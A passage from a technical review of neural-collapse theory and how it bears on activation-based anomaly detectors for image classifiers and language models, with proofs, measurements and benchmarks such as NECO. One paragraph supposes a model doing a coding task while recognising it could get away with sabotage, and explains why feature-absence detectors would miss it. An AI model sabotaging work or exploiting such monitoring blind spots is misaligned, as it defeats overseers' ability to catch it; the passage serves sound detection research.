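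The same identity makes the average cosine, a common measurement, uninformative. Abrahao (2026) notes in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that C centred vectors of equal length have an average pairwise cosine of −1/(C − 1), however they are arranged. Four vectors pointing to the corners of a square have cosines of 0 for the four neighbouring pairs and −1 for the two opposite pairs. Their average is −1/3, the same as for the corners of a regular tetrahedron, which form a true simplex. Evidence for NC2 must therefore show that the individual cosines are all alike. Abrahao withdrew some of his earlier evidence for this reason.

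Because the C centred means sum to zero, they span only C − 1 dimensions. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical case: a ResNet, a standard image network, with 512 dimensions in its last layer, classifying the ten classes of CIFAR-10. At full collapse, the training activations occupy ten points in a nine-dimensional subspace and leave the other 503 dimensions unused. Some networks have too few dimensions for this pattern. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) points out that the last layer of the image transformer ViT-B has 768 dimensions, while a simplex of ImageNet's thousand classes needs 999.

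A distance score would work very well with this geometry if unfamiliar inputs landed away from the ten points. The distance between two class means is r√(2C/(C − 1)), or about 1.49r for ten classes. If the remaining spread within a class is 0.01r in every direction, an activation halfway between two means is about 75 standard deviations from each. The 503 spare dimensions would also help. By NC3 none of them affects the logits, so an activation could lie far out in those dimensions, with a very large Mahalanobis distance, while the network still gave an ordinary answer with ordinary confidence.

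### Why the loss favours a simplex

A full account of training would have to follow every layer. Mixon and colleagues avoided this with the unconstrained features model. They assumed that the earlier layers are flexible enough to give each training example any activation, so they replaced those layers with activations that are free variables. Training then amounts to choosing the activations and the final layer together.

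Zhu and colleagues analysed the model with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. For one example, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that softmax gives the correct class. They added weight decay, a penalty on squared size, to the loss. In practice, weight decay applies to the weights of all layers, but in the model it applies to the final layer and the activations, on the grounds that limiting the weights in earlier layers also limits how large the activations can become.

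To see why the minimum is a simplex, we can start by holding the final layer fixed. Each training example's activation h then minimises its own cross-entropy plus a multiple of ‖h‖². Cross-entropy is convex in h and the penalty is strictly convex, so there is exactly one minimiser. It depends only on the example's label, so two training pictures of cats have the same activation, which is NC1.

Now let h_c be the shared activation of class c, and leave out the constants b_c. The loss for that class is

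log(1 + Σ over j ≠ c of exp(w_j·h_c − w_c·h_c))

Let the margin m_c be the correct logit minus the average of the wrong ones. Because the exponential is convex, the loss is at least log(1 + (C − 1)e^(−m_c)), and it reaches this value only when all the wrong logits are equal. This bound is also convex in m_c, so for a given average margin the total loss is smallest when every class has the same margin.

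The average margin works out to

(1/(C − 1)) Σ over c of (w_c − w̄)·h_c

where w̄ is the mean of the weight vectors. For a fixed total size of weights and activations, this sum is largest when every h_c is the same multiple of w_c − w̄, which is NC3. The mean w̄ itself must be zero, since it shifts all logits equally and so adds to the penalty without reducing the loss. Equal wrong logits now require the product w_j·w_c to be the same for every pair of classes. Vectors that sum to zero and have equal pairwise products also have equal lengths, and they form a simplex. This gives NC2, and NC4 follows because the largest logit then belongs to the nearest mean. The one exception is a penalty so strong that the best choice is to set everything to zero.

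Zhu and colleagues prove the result, including its constants, for balanced classes and at least as many dimensions as classes. When there are more dimensions than classes, they also prove that the loss has no misleading local minima. Every stationary point is either a simplex or a saddle with a downhill direction, so the usual training methods should not get stuck. They trained ResNets on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with three quite different optimisation methods, and the networks approached collapse with all three.

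Mixon and colleagues had earlier studied squared error instead of cross-entropy, looking at how training proceeds as well as where it ends. When training starts from very small random values, gradient descent first amplifies the part of the activations that already matches the final layer's weights, and this part grows exponentially. In a simulation with three classes, three examples per class and 15 dimensions, training ended closer to exact collapse when the starting values were smaller.

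### The theorem covers training inputs only

The proof determines the activations of the training examples but not those of any other input, because the unconstrained features model includes only the training examples. Mixon and colleagues acknowledged this limitation when they introduced the model, writing that their choice of feature maps "has no hope of generalizing to a test set".

Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks. At full collapse, the activations for its training pictures would sit at the corners of a triangle. The theorem allows the activation for a picture of a dog to land on the cat corner, in the middle of the triangle, or outside the triangle's plane. A distance score would be zero in the first case and very large in the other two. In their experiment, the dogs' activations largely overlapped those of the cats.

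Weight decay may even encourage this overlap, because weights that carried the difference between cats and dogs into the spare dimensions would add to the penalty without improving any prediction on the training set. Training could still leave such weights in place by accident, or because they help to separate cats from trucks.

Collapse on the training set is also weak evidence that a network has learned anything about its classes. Zhu and colleagues trained networks on randomly labelled images, and large enough networks still collapsed. A tight cluster labelled "cat" can therefore consist of unrelated pictures that the network has memorised, and its position would be a poor guide to whether a new input is normal.

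The gap also affects new inputs of a familiar kind. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet failed to collapse on the CIFAR-10 test images, and that in several settings more collapse on the training data went with worse test performance. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) relay the criticism from earlier work that collapse is therefore mainly a phenomenon of optimisation, and do not themselves claim that it explains how networks generalise. Consistent with that criticism, *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) describes networks that generalised well even though the researchers had deliberately suppressed collapse.

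The practical danger for a detector is false alarms. Suppose the spread within a class is 0.01r on the training images but 0.05r on fresh images of the same kind. A typical fresh image then lies about five training standard deviations from the class mean in each direction, and a detector with a threshold based on training activations would reject it. Builders can avoid this by setting the threshold on held-out normal examples, but this widens the region the detector treats as normal.

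Theories of detection built on collapse tend to rest on assumptions about how the network represents inputs outside the training set. Kim and Yoon assume that every in-distribution input, seen or unseen, lies closer to its class mean than half the distance between two means. From this they derive bounds on the variance of a normal input's distances to the class means. At exact collapse, one distance is zero and the rest are equal, so the variance is high. An activation in the middle of the simplex is equally far from every mean, so its variance is zero. But if an unfamiliar input, such as a dog, landed on the cat mean, its variance would be as high as a normal input's. Showing that unfamiliar inputs have low variance therefore requires a further assumption about where they land.

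### Deeper networks and unseen examples

Later work has removed some of the simplifications. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) explains that practical networks typically stop short of exact collapse because their last layers receive activations that are far from collapsed and cannot rearrange them arbitrarily. The paper models this by requiring the final activations to stay close to a given set of intermediate ones. It proves that training still reduces the spread within classes, though it may not eliminate it.

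Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, include the earlier layers that the unconstrained features model leaves out. They prove that when a ResNet or transformer is very deep, every setting of its weights that achieves the lowest possible penalised loss comes close to collapse, and they bound the remaining distance in terms of depth. This justifies the unconstrained features model for these networks, since the omitted layers do not prevent collapse when there are enough of them. However, the theorem applies only to the best possible weights, which training may not find, and it determines only where the training examples end up.

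One result covers examples outside the training set. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) studies a three-layer network in the mean-field regime, an idealisation for very wide layers. It proves that training by gradient flow (gradient descent in infinitely small steps) leads to both NC1 and a vanishing test error. However, the test examples come from the same source as the training data, and classifying them correctly requires only that their activations fall in the right cone, not that they land near the class mean. None of these results includes a comparable theorem for unfamiliar kinds of input.

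### Language models

A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Whether the theory applies depends partly on whether a context determines the next token. Súkeník and colleagues assume that identical contexts always have the same next token. Short contexts violate this, but long ones rarely repeat, so nearly every long context in the training data has only one next token.

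Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, studied why language models clearly represent which contexts resemble each other, when pushing the activations for different labels equally far apart should erase all trace of those similarities. They trained small transformers on artificial languages. In the simplest language, each of 800 inputs combines a shade of red or blue with a variety of one of four shapes, and the label is the combination of color and shape, such as "red circle". The eight labels don't indicate that "red circle" and "red square" are related.

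Around the 30th pass through the data, the largest model nevertheless placed inputs that shared a colour or shape closer together. By the 10,000th pass this structure had weakened, and the arrangement was closer to equal separation. Full collapse would make each class easier for a detector to describe, but the distances between classes would no longer reflect their resemblance. The detector therefore couldn't use those distances to predict where an input related to several classes would land.

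Abrahao argues that real language models cannot follow this path to the end. Take a group of two tokens, a and b, and let q be the probability that the model gives to a rather than b in a particular context. If q depends on the context, the activations must differ between contexts, because the final layer has nothing else to go on. The size of its weights also limits how much it can amplify a small difference. Abrahao turns this into a floor on the spread of activations:

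D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R²

Here D is the mean squared distance of the group's activations from their mean, q̄ is the average of q, R is an upper limit on the length of the difference between the two tokens' weight vectors, and I is the information the context carries about the choice. If the tokens are equally common and the context always determines the choice, I is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and the lower bound is about 2.8/R². Abrahao proves the bound for groups of two and conjectures it for larger groups.

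The title *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* overstates the theorem, because the floor only prevents the whole group from shrinking to one point. It would still allow every context that leads to *a* to share one activation and every context that leads to *b* to share another, as Zhao and colleagues observed in their toy languages. The evidence against this kind of collapse in real models is empirical. Across 14 language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Abrahao found that differences between contexts with the same next token made up 79–91% of the variance in activations, apart from one model at 69%. The share showed no consistent trend with model size. A detector for a language model therefore cannot rely on activations forming tight points, and has to distinguish anomalies from a large amount of ordinary variation in context.

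### Scaling an input without limit

Theory gives a definite answer for one kind of unfamiliar input, those far from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks whose nonlinear function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the rest of the computation is addition and multiplication by constants, so the logits are an affine function of the input, f(x) = Vx + a. Each pattern applies within a convex, flat-sided region of input space called a linear region, and a network has finitely many such regions.

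Take an input x and multiply it by an ever larger number α. The scaled input moves along a straight line. It cannot leave a convex region and come back, since the region would have to contain the whole stretch in between. With finitely many regions to pass through, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the logits of classes k and j is

f_k(αx) − f_j(αx) = α(v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j)

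where v_k is the k-th row of V. Let k be the class with the largest v_k·x. Unless two classes tie exactly, every gap between k and another class grows without limit. The softmax confidence in k is

1/(1 + Σ over j ≠ k of e^(−gap))

so it tends to 1. With two classes and a gap of 0.5α − 3, for instance, confidence is 50% at α = 6 and 99.9% at α = 20. The theorem holds for almost every x provided that no region's V has two identical rows, which would be very unusual in a trained network.

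Dividing the logits by a constant, a common way to make a network less confident, only moves the effect farther from the data. The architecture causes it. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, which compute their outputs from distances to the training examples, instead give every class nearly the same probability far from the data.

Distance scores do not fail in this way, because the growth in activations that drives confidence to 1 also increases their distance from the class means. In the final region the last-layer activation is affine too, say h(αx) = αUx + c, so V = WU. If confidence tends to 1, then (w_k − w_j)·Ux must be positive, so Ux cannot be zero. The activation therefore moves away from the training activations at a steady rate as α increases, and its Mahalanobis distance to every class mean grows without limit while confidence levels off near 1.

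Scores that first rescale activations to length one, as the nearest-neighbour method of Sun and colleagues does, lose this advantage. As α grows, the rescaled activation approaches the direction of Ux. If that direction is close to a class mean's, the score will look normal however large α becomes.

### Why realistic inputs rarely get there

Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are limited to the range from 0 to 1. In a test, they multiplied images of random noise by the smallest factor that produced 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. Most of the scaled images were no longer valid, because they had pixel values above 1.

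Networks can still be overconfident when pixel values are bounded. When the researchers clipped the scaled images to the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them. The argument about the final region can't explain these cases or guarantee them a large distance score, because the inputs never go far enough for growth along a ray to dominate.

Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low confidence on noise and on the highest-confidence images they could find near it. For CIFAR-10, this raised the median factor from 8.1 to 45.3 and cut the share of overconfident valid images from 99.9% to 3.4%. The theorem still applied to the new network, but the network's behaviour on valid images had changed almost completely. A network's behaviour on inputs it can receive depends much more on its training than on its behaviour at infinity.

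Many newer networks also contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a vector and divides the result by its standard deviation. Súkeník and colleagues use it in their model, where it gives every activation of dimension d the length √d. Multiplying a vector by a positive number does not change its normalised version, so if the first layer computes αu + b and then normalises, the result approaches the normalised version of u as α grows. The outputs of all later layers therefore approach fixed values too, so confidence no longer has to tend to 1 and the distance score stops growing.

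Nobody can scale a language model's input, because it is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each with a fixed vector. Normalisation then limits the size of later activations. A prompt that triggers harmful behaviour uses the same vocabulary as any other text, so its activations will lie far from normal ones only if the network's computation puts them there.

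## Measurements of where trained networks place their structure

The proofs about neural collapse establish where a network maps its training examples but don't constrain where it maps other inputs, so that has to be measured. Researchers have measured two kinds of concentration that are easy to confuse. Activations may form tight clusters, and the boundaries between linear regions may be dense in one part of the input space and nearly absent from another. A linear region is a set of inputs on which a ReLU network computes a single affine function.

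A network with a single input shows the difference. Let its last-layer activation be

h(x) = relu(2x + 1) − relu(2x − 1) − 1

Suppose the inputs of one class lie between −1.4 and −0.6, and those of the other between 0.6 and 1.4. Then h is −1 throughout the first class and 1 throughout the second, which is complete collapse. The two region boundaries, at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, fall in the gap between the classes. But x = 10, far from all the training data, also has the activation 1, and no boundary separates it from the second class. A detector that used activations or boundaries would classify it as normal. In the network h(x) = x, which has no collapse and no boundaries, a distance score would flag the same input. Strong concentration around the training data therefore does not guarantee that unfamiliar inputs will stand out.

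### Collapse in image classifiers

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks by pairing three standard image architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) with seven datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, and trying 10 to 25 learning rates for each pairing. For each of the 21 pairings, they kept the network with the lowest final test error and tracked its last layer through training. The class means became more equal in length, and the cosines between them approached −1/(C − 1) for C classes. The standard deviation of the cosines fell towards zero, so Abrahao's objection to average cosines does not apply here. The spread within classes kept shrinking long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images.

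The way they measured that spread matters for detection. The quantity is

tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / C

where Σ_W is the covariance within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. The pseudoinverse Σ_B⁺ inverts Σ_B in the directions where the class means differ and is zero in all others. The measure therefore compares spread within classes to spread between them, but only in those directions. For the ten-class ResNet with 503 spare dimensions, it ignores all 503, which are where a Mahalanobis detector stands to gain most. A falling value is good evidence that the classes are separating cleanly, but it leaves open how tightly normal activations are packed in the spare dimensions.

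Nearly all of these measurements also used training images. Only the fourth property, that the network picks the class with the nearest mean, was measured on test images. The network's classifications of those images differed from the nearest-mean rule less often as training continued. This does not show that new images land close to the nearest mean.

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* measures the mean squared distance of activations from their class mean, divided by the mean squared distance of the class means from the overall mean, counting every dimension. On training images this ratio usually fell close to zero, though VGG networks kept a noticeable spread on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, another collection of photographs. On test images it did not become negligible for any combination of dataset and architecture. The CIFAR-10 test images also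 failed a weaker criterion, which required only that they gather around any ten points, even if some images gathered around the wrong one.

Increasing a ResNet's training set from 12,500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images narrowed the gap between the spread on training images and the spread on test images. The test spread fell, which is the useful change for a detector, while the training spread rose. The researchers stopped training at a finite point, and they expect the training spread would eventually reach zero for every dataset size if training continued.

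The same researchers explain why complete collapse on new images would have a drawback. Suppose a network learns to sort CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups of five, and all images in a group produce the same activations. No later classifier that reads only those activations can name the right class more than 20% of the time, because the five classes in each group are indistinguishable. A detector reading the same activations couldn't tell them apart either. In their experiments, networks that had collapsed further on two broad groups were worse starting points for learning the finer classes.

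Earlier layers may keep more of this information. The researchers trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 handwritten digits and measured the spread in each layer. The last hidden layer collapsed earliest and most, the middle layer later and less, and the first layer least. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that earlier layers often separated foreign images better. But the researchers call this single small experiment preliminary, and they could not tell whether the earlier layers would have collapsed fully with more training.

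### Language models

Next-token prediction lacks the usual conditions for collapse. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, trained small transformers on TinyStories, a set of simple stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated. Each of the 29,233 different tokens in the stories is a class, but a simplex in the widest model's 1,024 dimensions can hold at most 1,025 classes. Some tokens are far more common than others, and the models made at most ten passes through the data. The context also often allows more than one next token. Over half of the sequences start with "Once upon a time", but only about three-quarters of those continue with a comma.

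Even so, the models moved partway towards collapse. Across widths of 64 to 1,024 and depths of 1 to 12 layers, each token's activations were less spread out, relative to the distances between tokens, in larger models trained for longer. These models' class means were also more evenly spread over a sphere, and their predictions agreed more often with the nearest-mean rule. The direct alignment between class means and final-layer weights did not improve with scale. Models closer to collapse tended to predict held-out text better, even among models that differed only in their random seeds.

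The trend in spread is weaker evidence than it looks. For two tokens c and j, Wu and Papyan measured it as

(σ_c² + σ_j²) / (2‖μ_c − μ_j‖⁴)

where σ_c² is the variance of the activations that precede token c. The more common form of the measure has the second power in the denominator. Now double every activation. The numerator grows by a factor of 4 and the denominator by 16, so the value falls to a quarter although the arrangement has exactly the same shape. If larger models have longer activations, they will look more collapsed on this measure for that reason alone. Abrahao traced a spurious trend of two orders of magnitude in his own earlier results to a measure with this extra factor. The agreement with the nearest-mean rule is safe from the objection, because doubling every vector leaves the nearest mean unchanged.

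Abrahao's newer measurements, which found most of the variance in 14 language models between contexts with the same next token, use shares of the total and so do not depend on scale. He ran the models on Wikipedia text, grouped the activations by the token that came next, and then grouped the tokens into ten categories by the similarity of their means. The total variance splits exactly into three parts:

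Σ_c n_c σ_c² + Σ_c n_c ‖μ_c − m_k(c)‖² + Σ_k N_k ‖m_k − μ_G‖²

The first part is the variation between contexts with the same next token, the second is the variation between tokens in a category, and the third is the variation between categories. Here n_c and N_k count the occurrences of token c and category k, k(c) is the category of token c, and m_k is the mean of category k. For Pythia-6.9B, the largest model he tested, the shares were 88.5%, 5.1% and 6.4%. A typical activation in this model is therefore about √(88.5/11.5) ≈ 2.8 times as far from its token's mean as that mean is from the overall mean. Under collapse this ratio would be near zero. The shares hardly changed when he tested about 24,000 tokens instead of about 560.

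Abrahao interprets the large first share as stored information about the context, not as collapse that training left unfinished. This is plausible, but his strongest evidence concerns the small second share. In all 16 combinations of model and grouping that he tested, the token means within a category were more spread out where the context had more influence on which token came next. The total variance showed no such relationship. The purpose of most of the variation in a language model's activations remains largely unexplained.

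The structure also changes during training, and the changes can reverse. In Zhao and colleagues' toy languages, similarities between labels appeared early and then faded. In Pythia models, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training, the share of variance that lay between categories peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps and fell to 5–7% by the middle of training. It then rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of six model sizes. Abrahao set four criteria before repeating the measurement on OLMo-2, another open model family, and the results met three of them. Because the geometry keeps changing, a developer who continues training a language model has reason to refit its detector.

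### Region boundaries during training

A boundary between linear regions is a place where one of the network's units switches on or off. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, estimated how many boundaries lie close to an input. They placed points a very short distance from the input, in both directions along 25 random perpendicular axes, and passed all 50 through the network. At each layer they counted the units that were on for some points and off for others. A high count means the network's behaviour changes often near the input.

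In most of the experiments, the count around the training data fell at first, rose until the network had fitted the training examples, and then fell again, often long after test accuracy had levelled off. For a simple layered network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, the final fall began after about 10,000 training steps. During that fall, the network also became more resistant to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. Similar late falls occurred in convolutional image networks and in a small GPT-style model trained on Shakespeare.

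They computed the regions exactly on flat slices through the input space to see where the region boundaries had moved. In one network, two windows close to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions. Two windows of the same area, away from the decision boundary, contained 33,273 and 32,018. They call this movement region migration. It leaves large regions around the training images, where the network computes one simple function, and many small regions near the decision boundary.

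A detector cannot identify an input as familiar from a low count of nearby boundaries, because in the digit experiments the count fell around both the training data and random points drawn uniformly from the range of possible images. A high count mostly indicates a point between two classes, which is often an ambiguous image of a familiar kind.

Migration is also less universal than collapse. It weakens or disappears with batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each unit's values using their mean and spread over a batch of examples. Humayun and colleagues explain that this step pulls boundaries towards the training data. When they trained a ResNet with it on the full ImageNet dataset, the count around test images rose throughout training. Papyan and colleagues, however, had found collapse in networks that used batch normalisation, including a VGG network to which they had added it.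 The two kinds of concentration therefore do not have to occur together, so evidence for one is poor evidence for the other.

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, turned the density of boundaries into a quantity that they could prove things about. They add a little random noise to the constant, or bias, at which each unit switches. They then define local complexity as the expected density of boundaries at a point, averaged over the data. It is approximately

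LC ≈ Σ_i E[ ‖∇z_i(x)‖ · ρ_i(z_i(x)) · 1_i(x) ]

Here z_i(x) is the value that unit i compares with its bias, and ρ_i is the bell curve of the noisy bias. The factor 1_i(x) is 1 if the unit can affect the output at x and 0 otherwise. A unit adds to the total when x is close to its switching point and z_i(x) changes quickly with x.

From this they prove that low local complexity limits how steep the network's output can be on average over the data. The bound includes correction terms and depends on how much later layers can magnify a change. In an experiment on 1,000 digits, local complexity and steepness both dropped late in training while robustness rose. Their other experiments gave less clear results, and they warn that the bound may not fully explain the relationship between local complexity and steepness.

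Patel and Montúfar connect this flatness to neural collapse, since a collapsed network is nearly constant around its training points. Flatness doesn't imply collapse as readily, because a network can be flat around every picture of a cat and still map two different cats to different values. Flatness makes small attacks less effective, but where it extends to the activations, it also makes detection harder. Inputs close to a training image then produce almost the same activations as that image, including inputs that a detector should flag.

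### Counting boundaries between two inputs

Another approach is to draw a straight line between two inputs and count how many units switch on or off along it. In *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, Özkan and Hirsch (2026) first calculated how many switches to expect before training. Take a unit in the first layer that computes wx + b, with w and b drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. It switches at x = −b/w, which lies between −1 and 1 exactly when |b| is smaller than |w|. This happens half the time, so a layer of 64 such units has 32 switches on that interval on average. They also derive formulas for deeper layers and more input dimensions.

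They then trained small networks to classify breast tumours as malignant or benign from 30 measurements, using a standard dataset of 569 cases. Before training, lines between two held-out malignant cases crossed 46.5 boundaries on average, compared with a predicted 47.1. Lines between a malignant and a benign case crossed 70.6, compared with a predicted 71.0. The table gives the changes after training, averaged over 50 combinations of data split and random seed.

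| Line between | Two-layer network, total | Three-layer network, first layer | Three-layer network, third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two malignant cases | −24.1% | −7.7% | −48.5% |
| Two benign cases | −22.5% | −7.6% | −45.1% |
| One of each | +18.6% | +7.6% | +30.5% |
| Two random points | −4.3% | 0.0% | −17.7% |

In all 50 combinations, the totals decreased within classes and increased between them. The effect grew with depth, as collapse did in the small digit network. The cases were held out from training, so this reorganisation extends to new inputs of a familiar kind, which the original measurements of collapse could not show.

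The random points served as a check that training had not simply removed boundaries everywhere, but they do not test detection. Detection would require comparing the number of boundaries between a familiar case and an unfamiliar one with the number between two familiar cases of the same class. Özkan and Hirsch did not measure the lines needed for this comparison. The boundaries that training added lie between malignant and benign cases, both of which are familiar. The study also covers only one small medical dataset, as they acknowledge.

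### Do boundaries mark the edge of the familiar?

The most direct test of region boundaries as a warning sign came from interpretability research. Researchers often treat a direction in activation space as representing a feature, such as fur, and the length along it as the feature's strength. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) scaled up a classifier's hidden activations for a picture of a cougar, and the classifier output "cheetah". So a direction keeps its meaning only within some range of lengths. They proposed that region boundaries mark the ends of that range, and that the predicted class should tend to change where an activation crosses many boundaries in a short distance.

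"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" mainly studies InceptionV1, an image classifier. Later layers divide the activation space of an earlier layer into regions, which the paper calls polytopes. Each polytope has a code that records which later units are on. To estimate the density of polytope boundaries between two activations, the researchers counted the places where the codes differ and divided by the distance between the activations. If the codes differ in 300 places and the distance is 20, the density is 15 boundaries per unit of distance. This slightly undercounts the crossings, because a unit that switches on and off again along the way has the same state in both codes.

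Density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. The difference was small but far too consistent to be chance. It was larger in later layers and absent in an untrained network. This agrees with the tumour study and supports the weaker idea that boundaries follow distinctions the network has learned.

The prediction about range was less well supported. Black and colleagues took the activation for an image and shortened and lengthened it without changing its direction. As they shortened it, the density of boundaries peaked about halfway to the origin. They found such a dense shell in every direction they tried, even directions made of random noise, but not in untrained networks. As they lengthened it, the activation crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the predicted class still changed many times. They concluded that boundaries seem to mark only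 the inner end of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

The predicted class can change without crossing a boundary, because each logit is an affine function of the scale α within a region. For example, if the logits of two classes are 2α + 3 and 3α, they are 5 and 3 at α = 1 but 11 and 12 at α = 4, so the prediction changes from the first class to the second although no unit has switched. A detector that counted boundaries would miss this kind of failure. The shell also helps little on its inner side, since it surrounds the origin in noise directions as well as in those of real images, and so can't be used to distinguish familiar directions from meaningless ones.

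### Shorter activations and missing features

Many unfamiliar inputs nevertheless end up on the inner side. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets with various kinds of shift, including increasingly corrupted CIFAR-10 images and artistic renderings of ImageNet classes. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' predictions often moved towards a constant answer, which was usually close to the best guess someone could make without seeing the input.

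For a classifier, the best constant guess is the list of class frequencies. If class c makes up a share π_c of the training data and the network always gives it probability p_c, the average cross-entropy is −Σ π_c log p_c, which is smallest when p_c = π_c. The researchers traced the drift toward this guess to activation vectors that were shorter for unfamiliar inputs. As the activation vector h shrinks, the final layer's constants b_c increasingly determine the output.

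Hein and colleagues' theorem gives the opposite result, longer activations and growing confidence, but it concerns inputs scaled up without limit. Corrupted photographs instead tend to lack the patterns that the network's units respond to. Both results can hold, so neither a long nor a short activation is a reliable sign by itself.

How easily the default answer can be detected depends on the balance of classes in the training data. With ten equally common classes, the default answer gives each a probability of 10%, which can be detected with a simple confidence score. If 90% of the training examples belong to one class, the default answer gives that class a probability of 90%, which looks like an ordinary prediction.

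A distance score can use the shortening directly. If the class means lie at distance r from the origin and the normal spread is 0.01r in each direction, an activation that points towards a class mean but has half its length is 50 standard deviations away from it. Rescaling all vectors to length one would hide this difference, yet it improved Mahalanobis distance in Müller and Hein's tests. Evidently, differences in length among normal inputs often harm that score more than the shortening of unfamiliar inputs helps it.

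In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue more generally that detectors based on a classifier's logits work by responding to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. An unfamiliar animal activates fewer of the units that respond to known animals, so its largest logit is lower. The hypothesis also predicts that a detector will miss an unfamiliar object when a familiar one appears beside it, because the familiar object produces a strong response.

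Mechanistic anomalies may often resemble that second picture. A model that does its usual coding task while also working out that it could now get away with sabotage would still activate all the features the task requires. Its activations need not be shorter than usual, and a detector that looks for missing features would find none missing.

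## Benchmarks of detectors built on neural collapse

Several research groups have built anomaly scores based on neural collapse. To test a score, they take an existing classifier, usually trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in a hundred classes) or ImageNet. They score new images of the classifier's own classes and images from other datasets, then measure how well the score separates the two groups.

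### The share of an activation inside the class subspace

At full collapse, the training activations use only as many dimensions as the class means span. NECO, the detector of Ben Ammar and colleagues, measures how much of a new activation lies in those dimensions. It runs the training set through the network and uses principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. It keeps the first few of these directions, projects the new activation h(x) onto them, and divides the length of the projection by the full length:

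NECO(x) = ‖P h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖

Here P is the projection. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a high score indicates a normal input. Suppose activations have three entries and the first two axes are the principal directions. The activation (3, 4, 0.5) has a projection of length 5 and a full length of √25.25 ≈ 5.025, so it scores 0.995. The activation (1, 1, 2) has a projection of length √2 and a full length of √6, so it scores 0.577. A threshold between these scores would flag only the second activation.

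If the final layer ignores the third axis, (3, 4, 12) produces the same logits as (3, 4, 0.5) but scores only 5/13 ≈ 0.385.

Collapse determines where training images go, so NECO needs a further assumption about foreign ones. Ben Ammar and colleagues propose a fifth property of collapse, under which the mean activation of the foreign data becomes perpendicular to every class mean:

cos(μ_c, μ_foreign) → 0 for every class c

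To test it, they trained a ResNet and a vision transformer (an image classifier that uses a language model's architecture) on CIFAR-10. At regular intervals during training, they measured the cosines between the class means and the mean activation for each of two datasets the networks were not trained on, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number photographs. The average magnitude of the cosines fell to low values as training went on.

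This evidence concerns the mean of the foreign data, not individual images. The activations (3, 0, 1) and (−3, 0, 1) have the mean (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to the plane of the first two axes, but each scores 0.949. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge this and hypothesize that foreign images also form their own cluster, perpendicular to the simplex. Their plots of the first two principal directions support this hypothesis, since the foreign images lie near the origin. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the ResNet, because its last-layer activations are averages of ReLU outputs, which can't be negative and so can't cancel out in this way.

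*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) proves that, with full collapse and no bias terms in the final layer, a group of images meets the assumption that its average activation is perpendicular to the class means exactly when the network's average output over the group favours no class. The network may be unsure about every image, or it may give confident answers spread evenly over the classes. If a single image's activation is exactly perpendicular, its logits are all equal, so softmax confidence would flag it too. NECO can therefore add most for activations that lie partly inside the class subspace and partly outside it.

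Ben Ammar and colleagues tested NECO on an ImageNet vision transformer with five out-of-distribution datasets, including textures, scenery, and plants and animals. NECO reached an average AUROC of 0.941, against 0.883 for softmax confidence, and an FPR95 of 27.5%, against 45.0%. But for transformers, NECO multiplies the ratio by the largest logit. That logit alone had an FPR95 of 33.1%, so the geometry accounts for 5.6 of the 17.5 percentage points by which NECO lowers FPR95 relative to softmax confidence.

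NECO's results on a ResNet were mixed. When the network was trained on CIFAR-10 and the foreign images came from CIFAR-100 and a set of house numbers, NECO's AUROC was 0.913, against 0.886 for softmax confidence. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100, NECO was worse than softmax confidence at detecting CIFAR-10 images (0.703 against 0.754), which are more similar to the training images than house numbers are, and harder to detect.

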